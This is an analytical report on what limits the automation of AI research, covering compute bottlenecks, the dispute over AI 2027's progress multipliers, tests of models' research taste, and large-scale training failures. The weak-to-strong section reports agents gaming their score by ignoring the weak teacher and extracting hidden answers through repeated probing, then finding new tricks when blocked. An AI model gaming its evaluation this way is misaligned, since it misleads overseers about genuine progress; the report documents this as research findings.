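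Another test is whether an input stands idle. Chips that are often free while researchers write code aren't what limits the lab, and neither are researchers who spend half the week waiting for chips. Constant use is much weaker evidence that an input is the limit. The chips in Kokotajlo and Lifland's typical month are always busy because the lab arranges the work that way. People also fill their time, and Kwa reports that METR staff use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. It helps to look at the least valuable work each input is doing. If the least valuable run on the cluster is still one the lab badly wants, chips are scarce.

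The most direct test is to estimate how much time one more unit of each input would save. In the 22-day cycle, making running 10% faster saves 0.9 days, compared with 0.45 days for coding and 0.36 for reviewing. The lab can then compare these savings with the resources each would require. A review takes four days but involves only half a day of work, so one more reviewer might remove most of the delay. Shortening the run probably means taking chips from another project.

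Researchers have estimated how much faster or slower they would work with more or less computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland collected an informal Twitter poll with 185 answers, in which the median respondent expected ten times as much compute to make their research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers gave median estimates of 1.18 times their present speed with ten times the compute and 0.6 times with a tenth of it. If compute were the only limit, ten times as much would make them nearly ten times as fast. But these respondents probably use much less compute than researchers at frontier labs, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a frontier researcher with a tenth of the compute would work at 0.4 times the present speed.

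*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical lab with the usual amount of compute but fewer researchers and less time to work. According to the argument, readers who expect this lab to make much less progress should expect a lab with a great many very fast automated researchers to make correspondingly more. That follows only if adding labour speeds up progress as much as removing it slows progress. The six researchers did not expect this of compute. They said that losing nine-tenths of it would slow them by a factor of 1.7, but that having ten times as much would speed them up by a factor of only 1.18. Labour may behave differently, but showing that would take separate evidence.

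Little has been published that would let an outsider run these tests on a real lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names a bottleneck that benchmarks of AI research skill leave out: the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that there is no direct evidence on how much time-consuming processes could slow progress.

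### The dispute over AI 2027's multipliers

Newman applied Amdahl's law to the largest numbers in the debate, the AI research progress multipliers that Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast gives for a series of milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland released a revamped model in December 2025, but the dispute concerns the April 2025 figures. The last column below inverts Amdahl's ceiling to show the largest share of the cycle that AI could fail to speed up at each multiplier, if everything else took no time.

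| Milestone | What the AI system can do | Multiplier | Largest unaided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the lab's best engineer, 30 times faster, with 30 agents for every human researcher | 5 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best researcher, with the same speed and numbers | 25 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research that exceeds the best researcher's by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 | 0.4% |

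A final milestone, superintelligence in every field, has a multiplier of 2,000.

Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for bottlenecks. They assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but would barely speed up waiting, discussion and analysis. In the 22-day cycle, that would give an S of only 1.29. They got to 5 by estimating what a lab could do differently once coding took almost no time. It could move all its compute to the best project (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer runs (1.2 to 2) and design more informative ones (1.1 to 1.5). They also applied a reduction because the agents would all share the same blind spots. The factors combine to 5.8, which they lowered to 5 and called a guess.

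The same method gave 417 times the normal pace for a superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high. They instead used estimates based on surveys, starting from a lab where everyone works 30 times faster on the same chips. They guessed that the shortage of compute would cut progress to 22% of that rate, or about 7 times the normal pace. They then raised the estimate for more agents and better average skill and lowered it for a lack of diversity, which gave about 26 times the normal pace.

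Newman objected that speed-ups this large are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast, and he called a 2,000-fold speed-up "pricing to perfection". He also expected AI to become good at running experiments well before it became good at choosing them.

The forecast already contained an answer to a simpler version of this objection. Imagine an AI system that chooses experiments far better than people do but can't help to carry them out, and suppose that carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law caps the time saved at a factor of two. But if the chosen experiments are each worth three times as much, the lab makes three times the progress without saving any time at all. The multiplier is therefore a product:

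M = V × S

where V is how much more progress each cycle brings and S is how much faster the cycles go. Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude that choosing experiments that are N times more valuable multiplies progress by N, whatever happens to the rest of the process.

The arithmetic is right, and it means that a ceiling on S is not a ceiling on M. How large V could become is unknown, because nobody has measured it for AI systems with better judgement than people. In *When Decades Become Days*, his Second Thoughts essay on the forecast, Newman accepts that AI might one day choose better experiments and make each one cheaper. But he disputed that progress is simply the product of two factors. AI research involves many activities, and a better choice of experiments may do little for some of them, such as finding a way to judge subjective answers. Lifland replied that this was a more sophisticated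 objection than the one the forecast had addressed.

Ryan Greenblatt answered differently, arguing that each milestone refers to the AI system's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher has to do everything at least as well as the people it replaces, including whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck, so the definition rules out Newman's ten unaided activities. Even if the system were only slightly better than people at those ten, it would do them 30 times faster. The 1% of the work that had limited the speedup to 100 times would then limit it to 3,000 times. One of the forecast's authors said this went slightly too far, since a superhuman researcher could be slightly worse than people at a few activities.

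Greenblatt concluded that an argument against the larger multipliers had to be about computing power. He compared AI research with pure mathematics, which he assumed needs none. A vast number of copies of the thousand best mathematicians, thinking a thousand times faster, should make progress more than a thousand times faster, however varied the work is. AI research also needs experiments, and he thought the computing power they use could matter a great deal. He thought the forecast's multipliers were too high, but that its estimates of how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next were somewhat too long.

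Newman agreed that his argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean a system that does the work of a person with that job title, not one that can do everything that goes into a better model. He did not concede that the broader kind of system would arrive as soon as the forecast implied. He argued that the 1.5 to 10 years the forecast gave people to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher is unreasonably short under the broad definition, and that the multipliers should be smaller under the narrow one.

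He also still thought that before the milestones, when AI systems will do some of the work too badly to be useful, a large number of fast agents that choose poor experiments might be worth very little. People would have to keep choosing the experiments. Greenblatt's definitions don't cover this case, because they describe systems without that weakness. An estimate for a lab whose tools are good at some activities and poor at others still needs a separate s_i for each activity.

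## Choosing experiments and judging results

The research part of an iteration consists of forming a hypothesis, designing a test, picking its scale, reading the result and deciding whether to scale up. Its core is choosing experiments, which Newman expected AI systems to learn later than running them. Research takes fewer hours than coding, but it determines what the code and chips are used for. In the formula M = V × S, it mostly affects V, the progress each cycle brings. The skill it requires is research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, say also includes picking interesting problems.

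### From a hypothesis to a decision

Suppose a model often makes mistakes in long calculations. A researcher suspects that its pretraining text contains too many faulty worked solutions, and proposes a filter to remove them. Because this hypothesis includes a cause, the researcher can predict that scores should improve in calculation but not in reading comprehension, and that removing more faulty pages should help more. If the hypothesis were only that a better filter will help, the researcher would learn almost nothing from an unchanged score.

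The researcher can first test the filter without any training, by reading 200 of the pages it would remove. If most of the solutions on those pages are correct, the filter needs more work before the lab uses any chips to test it. The next test compares two training runs that differ only in the filter. Both runs should use the same amount of text, since a change in the score might otherwise come from training on less text. The researcher should also choose the evaluation and the smallest worthwhile gain before seeing any results, because with enough evaluations to pick from, almost any change looks good on one of them.

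Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on March 2024 interviews with five current or former lab researchers. One described a non-coding bug in which a researcher misunderstands a question, runs the experiment, and realises only from the results that the question was misguided. The interviewee thought avoiding such mistakes in every experiment would make research significantly more efficient.

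The model in the trial has to be big enough for the effect to appear. A model with 14 million parameters can't do long calculations with or without the filter, so a trial at that size would show no difference.

Reading the result is harder than comparing two numbers. Training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as the order of the data, end with different scores. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores across such repeats, and the researcher runs each version n times, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the measured difference) is

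σ × √(2/n)

Suppose σ, the standard deviation between runs, is half a point and the filter really adds half a point. With one run of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.71 points, which is larger than the gain. Reducing it to half the gain takes eight runs of each version. If each run uses 800 GPU-hours, like the 50-hour RL experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model, the 16 runs use 12,800 GPU-hours. Testing many ideas also makes it more likely that a useless change will look like an improvement by chance. If a team tries 20 useless changes once each against a well-measured baseline, the best of them will on average look 0.9 points better than the baseline.

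### What a wrong choice costs

When a small trial looks good, the lab has to decide whether to repeat it on a larger model. A four-day trial on 256 GPUs, about the size of the biggest Tülu 3 experiments, would use 24,576 GPU-hours, as much as 31 of the small trials.

Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, of which ten work. Its small trials pass 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, so it scales up eight good ideas and 18 bad ones. The large trials of the 18 bad ideas use about 442,000 GPU-hours, more than five times as much as all the small trials together. If the lab can run only one large trial at a time, they also take 72 days.

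Running every small trial twice would take only 80,000 more GPU-hours. If that halved the number of bad ideas that pass, the lab would avoid nine large trials, saving 221,000 GPU-hours and 36 days. A researcher can save more time here by knowing which results to doubt than by writing code faster.

The lab also dropped two good ideas. That mistake is harder to notice, because nobody runs the large trial that would have revealed it.

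### Why small results fail at large scale

A small trial can give the wrong answer for a large model even when there is no noise. One of Forethought's interviewees gave two examples of methods that may need scale to work. The first, generative adversarial networks, has one model make images and another try to tell them from real ones. The second, RL from human feedback, trains a model on people's preferences between answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the interviewee thought it might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that had tested it only on the smaller models could have abandoned one of the main methods of post-training.

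The opposite error is to adopt a change that helps small models only because it makes up for a weakness larger models don't have. The filter might help a small model with arithmetic that a larger one would learn anyway. Testing at two or three sizes gives some warning. If the filter adds two points at 1 billion parameters and one point at 8 billion, it may add nothing at 400 billion. But each larger size takes more compute to test, so the check is hardest to run near the size of the final model, where the results matter most.

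### Agents on a problem with a clear score

AI agents have the best chance of doing research well when every idea gets a quick and reliable score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project, picked such a problem. A strong model has to learn a task from the answers of a much weaker model, some of which are wrong. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

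PGR = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

P is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak model, P_weak is the weak model's own performance, and P_strong is the strong model's performance after learning from correct answers. A method scores 0 if the strong model only matches the weak model's performance.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents had no fixed workflow, and they tended to test doubtful assumptions using little compute before committing to full training, as a good researcher would.

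People still did much of the work that requires taste. They chose the problem, partly because it suits automation, built the scoring, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

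People also had to check whether high scores were genuine. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

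When the researchers applied the agents' best method to new tasks, it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, both well above the researchers' own methods. The second-best method worked on maths but made coding worse. The project's models had only 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the hardest test was whether a result would hold on a production model. Wen and colleagues took a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It added half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this partly to their set-up, since they tried only one idea and one simple way of reading the larger model's preferences. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had worked with.

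Anthropic argues that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That strategy needs short experiments that use little compute, and in this project a training run took less than two hours. A lab can't work this way when each trial occupies 256 GPUs for four days.

### Measuring taste against experts

An agent that codes well can get good results from mediocre ideas, so a test of research taste has to separate taste from coding skill. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the model or human expert being tested only describes experiments and interprets results. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports what happened. The test has eight tasks, such as choosing pretraining data, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the best expert attempt at each task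 sets the standard.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 20 GPU-hours and the model needed ten, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differ greatly between tasks.

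The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Most of the recent improvement is therefore in reaching good results sooner. These trends don't establish how far that can make up for a shortage of chips.

Models remained worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

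Models also did worse when they had to judge their own progress. Researchers often have to build their own measure of success, and on four of the tasks Jaffe and Sherburn made the models do the same by withholding the validation data and the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall isn't statistically significant. The 0.54 probably understates the model's performance, because the experts it was compared with had the score to work with.

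Another part of taste is predicting results, since an experiment with a predictable outcome is hardly worth running. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance at guessing which of two published ideas would perform better. A system the researchers trained for the task was right 77% of the time. In a later test of 1,173 experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict each experiment's score. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that noise allows.

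In all eight tasks, the problem is already chosen, the work needs only one GPU, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. A lab that has to wait a week for an ambiguous result from a large cluster has a harder job.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested models' research judgment using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took a wrong turn that they later corrected. A model saw only the work up to that point and proposed the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

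In November 2025, Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the researcher in 51% of the 129 such moments. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the rise is probably real.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of those. A model that wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win more than half overall only if the researcher had gone wrong in over two-thirds of all decisions.

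Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge compared a path it knew had gone wrong with an untested one, which could favour the model. The test is better evidence that models are improving than of how good they are.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) carried out experiments that AI models suggested. Six models each worked on seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies of the same model. Each time, the researcher or team proposed and ranked five small experiments. One of the 84 rounds produced nothing because the model's provider refused the request, which left 415 experiments. Other agents attempted all of them, including those ranked last. Three AI auditors judged the results and, together with two AI judges of novelty, rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new.

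The models were much less impressive at choosing among their own proposals. Their first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But taking whichever experiment the model had written down first worked about as well, trailing the model's ranking by three percentage points (confidence interval for the difference −8 to 15). Kanke's results can't show whether people would have chosen better, because the study included no human researchers for comparison and the auditors were AI models.

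### Two unpublished research questions

Research projects also require people to decide what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had no access to the paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in kind.

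Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra GPU credits to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did the engineering without help, and their early hypotheses resembled the ones the original authors had started with. But they gave up on good ideas after weak tests, often on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and did not change its approach again, though it had about 110 hours left. Both spent less than half of their budgets for model use. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

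In a rerun of the second question, GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. It used more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and had already answered the papers' research questions in their own way. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both have stronger successors.

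Opus 4.8 did much better in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, where its compute multiplier was 0.84, close to the level of the best experts. Those tests supplied a fixed problem and a score, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as good evidence and did this badly.

### What researchers hand over

OpenAI also looked at what its research organisation uses coding agents for, sorting the tokens they produced into Epoch AI's six phases. In January 2026, most of the work was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

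Planning's share of the tokens doesn't show how much planning the agents did, because a plan takes far fewer tokens than the code that carries it out. Even if agents had made every plan at OpenAI, planning might still have been a small share of the tokens.

OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale them up. Kanke cites a risk assessment of agents inside four frontier labs in early 2026, in which METR found no evidence that any of the labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

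### Is taste the last human advantage?

Anthropic says that, for now, people are better than AI at research judgment, which means picking problems worth solving, knowing whether to believe a result, and abandoning approaches that lead nowhere. This could mean that AI progress will keep depending on the number of people with good research judgment, however easy everything else becomes.

Anthropic disputes this. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Anthropic says Claude already does well. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, Anthropic argues, researchers who hand it the rest of the work can direct far more projects. Anthropic also thinks models may eventually acquire taste, as they have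 other skills they once lacked.

Some of Jaffe and Sherburn's results support the claim about incremental progress. They had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final solutions, and it found no components that were new to the research literature. The human experts' solutions had none either. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component. Opus 5.5 could outperform the best experts on these tasks without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that progress may slow if further gains require deeper ideas.

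Incremental work also needs judgment, because fixing what breaks and trying again only helps if the researcher can tell an improvement from noise. Models did this less well than experts. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had reasonable ideas at the start but failed at the later, more routine decisions about whether the evidence was good enough and when to start again.

Having more projects also makes choosing harder. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with capable models, now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. A lab with ten times as many proposals and the same number of chips has to reject a larger share of the proposals, and a poor choice displaces more good alternatives.

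Anthropic's argument is most convincing for work that can be scored quickly and reliably, such as making training code run faster. It is weaker for questions where nobody has yet worked out what to measure. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development involves such questions, and their two rejected papers matter for a lab's pace only to the extent that its progress depends on answering them.

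## Engineering: writing code, running training and merging changes

Once a researcher has chosen an experiment, somebody has to make it run. If it works, somebody has to add the change to a main model, which trains on thousands of chips instead of a few. Anthropic counts writing the code, building the infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering. One person often does both engineering and research, but engineering has its own delays, and labs have handed more of it to agents than of any other part of the cycle.

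### From a trial to thousands of chips

The code for a small experiment is usually an existing training program with one thing changed. The researcher runs it for a few minutes to see whether it crashes and then launches the trial.

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so a main run needs software that divides the work. Each group of chips trains on different text. Within a group, some chips hold the early layers of the model and others the later ones, and several chips may share the arithmetic of a single layer. After every training step, the groups combine the adjustments they calculated, and the next step can't begin until the slowest chip has finished.

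Communication between chips also slows with distance. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. A message to another rack nearby takes seven times as long as one within the same rack, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Engineers therefore keep the chips that exchange the most data close together.

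Small trials don't reveal all of these problems. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that methods developed in small tests often perform poorly at full scale. Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, keep improving the training program during a run.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two engineering problems at Reflection, which trained an open model with 501 billion parameters. In one, a routine that rescales numbers inside the model took up so much of each chip that the chip couldn't exchange data at the same time. Replacing the routine cut the time per training step by 10%, which saves about two days on a three-week run. In the other, a software library gave incorrect results on Reflection's new chips with one setting of the model's design. The engineers chose a setting that more libraries supported,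 which let experiments resume sooner with no loss of quality.

### How a large run fails and recovers

In ordinary large-scale training, every GPU has to work at the same time. If one fails, the whole job stops and goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. The system has to notice the failure, replace the faulty machine, reconnect the chips, load the checkpoint and repeat any training done since that checkpoint.

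*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on an older family of models, gave outsiders one of the first detailed counts of interruptions in a large training run. Over 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Operators planned 47 of those stops, for example to update firmware or change the data. Meta attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so it lost less than 17 minutes per stop on average.

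Reflection's 2026 pretraining run was shorter, at 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, and had more trouble. The job recovered from a failure 103 times, about five times a day. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes, of which 5.5 went to detecting the failure, shutting the job down and rescheduling it, and 4.2 to starting the training program. The GPUs then needed 50 minutes to get back to 95% of full speed, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before its speed had recovered.

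Reflection measured goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that remain in the final model. It was 77% for the whole run, so about five days did not contribute to the final model. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, which leaves about 80 hours of lost time. At the median recovery time, the 103 recoveries would have taken only 17 hours. Most of the 80 hours must have gone to repeating work done since the last checkpoint and to recoveries that took much longer than the median.

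For the last fifth of the training steps, the engineers relaunched the job with all the fixes they had collected, including better detection of faulty hardware and a different checkpoint schedule. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. At that level throughout, the run would have taken about 18 days instead of 22, although part of the difference is time the cluster spent on other work. No other activity can shorten a final training run in the same way, and everything that depends on the new model has to wait for the run to finish.

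Goodput also leaves out the slow return to full speed after a restart. This slowdown meant the chips averaged 18% of their theoretical peak instead of the 21% they reached in steady running, a further loss of one seventh.

Failures become a much bigger problem at the largest scale. Salpekar and colleagues describe a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is usual, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours. The same rate on 100,000 GPUs would mean one every 50 minutes, but Meta's figure at that size is one every 18 minutes. Recovery also takes longer because more GPUs have to reconnect, a step that takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At 100,000 GPUs, recovery takes ten of every 18 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time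 for training.

Even the 44% leaves out repeated work. *PHOENIX* (2026) calculates that a failure destroys 16.7 minutes of training on average if a job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and each step takes 20 seconds. Those checkpoints are 33 minutes apart, so a job that failed exactly every 18 minutes would never reach the next one. Labs at this scale have to save far more often. Wan and colleagues developed a way to save after every step that slows training by less than 0.9%.

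Meta addressed this by dividing the job into groups of several thousand GPUs that can fail separately. When a chip breaks, only its group stops while the others keep training. The repaired group copies the current state from healthy GPUs, contributes nothing for one step, and is then in sync with the rest. This cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised useful training time to 80%. At that rate, a run that needs 30 days of uninterrupted training would take about 38 days, compared with 68 at 44%. To test whether the missing groups harm the model, Meta ran experiments on 256 GPUs and extrapolated. It found no significant effect on final quality, but the test was small for a method meant for runs 400 times the size.

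The table compares these runs. The last column is only roughly comparable, since the companies count lost time differently.

| Run | GPUs | Time between stops | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,000 | 2.8 hours | Over 90% |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 77% overall, 92% after fixes |
| Meta's recurring job | 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, whole job restarts | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
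| Meta, one group restarts | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

ByteDance reached 97% in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, so Beam's 77% isn't normal for a run that size. Reflection was pretraining what became its first released model, and its engineers were still fixing the system during the run.

### Finding the fault

Thousands of chips may stand idle while engineers look for the cause of a failure. Wan and colleagues collected three months of incidents from 778,135 training jobs, most of them far smaller than a final run. Failures that produced a clear error message took about a minute to detect and two to 15 minutes to locate. Hangs, in which a job stops making progress without reporting an error, made up 9.9% of incidents and were much harder to detect and locate. The software that connects the chips can wait 30 or 60 minutes before it times out, and ByteDance's engineers once took more than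 an hour and a half to diagnose a hang by hand. On a job with 10,000 GPUs, 90 idle minutes would waste 15,000 GPU-hours, enough for 18 of the RL trials on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Ordinary software now does much of the search for the machine that caused a training job to hang. Meta's tool collects records from every GPU every few seconds, works out which GPUs are waiting for which others, and flags the one that all the others are ultimately waiting for as the likely cause. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs in jobs with hundreds of GPUs, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. ByteDance takes a cruder approach, removing a whole group of suspect machines, some of which may be fine, instead of looking for the faulty one. *Leto* (2026) cites figures from 19 large ByteDance jobs in which 22.7% of failures went away after a restart on the same hardware.

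The worst faults don't stop the job. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number and reports no error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happens every week or two while it trains its Gemini models. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. Meta now has servers repeat the same short piece of training under conditions where the results should never vary, so a server whose results differ is faulty.

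Engineers also stop runs deliberately. At ByteDance, 17.3% of incidents were manual restarts to change code or data, and one job on 1,000 GPUs ran in 28 separate stretches over ten days. ByteDance avoids some of these restarts by holding a code change until the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway. If the job then crashes again, engineers don't know at first whether the new code or the hardware caused it. After a manual restart, they sometimes repeat a few training steps to check that the new code gives exactly the same results as the old.

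### What agents have changed

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of production code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more when it includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% may be too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically. These percentages don't measure Claude's share of the work, since engineers still tell Claude what to build and review the result.

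Merged code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the productivity gain. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. This suggests that Claude has mostly added code instead of replacing code that engineers would have written. Even if some lines were miscounted, engineers' own output probably hasn't fallen by anything like 80%.

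Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes didn't bring the next model forward by anything close to four years, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI measured 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent runtime for every eight-hour workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, total agent runtime was less than the time people worked. The ratio shows how quickly agent use has spread, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes, because an hour of runtime counts the same whether the agent succeeds, fails or does something trivial.

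The number of experiments per active experimenter measures iteration speed more directly. In August 2026, it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, and it has risen along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says its compute also grew significantly over the period. More chips would have allowed more experiments even without agents, and the published figures can't show how much each contributed. They also count good and badly chosen experiments equally.

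Researchers at OpenAI now ask each other for technical help less often. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the traffic. Several teams that held office hours to help with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Agents that answer at once could speed up research more than counts of lines of code or staff time suggest, because a question that takes a colleague ten minutes to answer may leave the researcher who asked it waiting half a day.

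Agents can also help fix large-scale failures. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two or three days. The company chose this single example, but faster engineering saves the most during failures like this, because chips sit idle while someone looks for the cause.

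Claims about making training itself faster need more caution. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't predict gains in real training. Reflection's engineers were pleased with a 10% gain on a system they had already tuned.

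People still have to step in on longer tasks. In the six months before September 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs help at midnight may wait until morning, so the number of agents a researcher can usefully run depends partly on how often the agents get stuck. Interventions may become rarer as models improve. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged the results.

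### When reviewers can't keep up

If writing code takes almost no time, checking it takes a larger share of the cycle. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, which warns that it could come to limit AI development as a whole. The company now has Claude review proposed changes before they merge. In a test on old code, Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which makes it useful as an extra check.

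The most detailed evidence on how AI coding tools affect code review comes from outside the frontier labs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect before it merges. The company didn't limit how much its developers could spend on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to the industry average.

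The researchers collected 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Because developers began using AI in different months, the researchers could compare each person's output before and after they started, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Only 564 developers had enough months of activity to include in the estimates, and 113 of those never adopted the tools.

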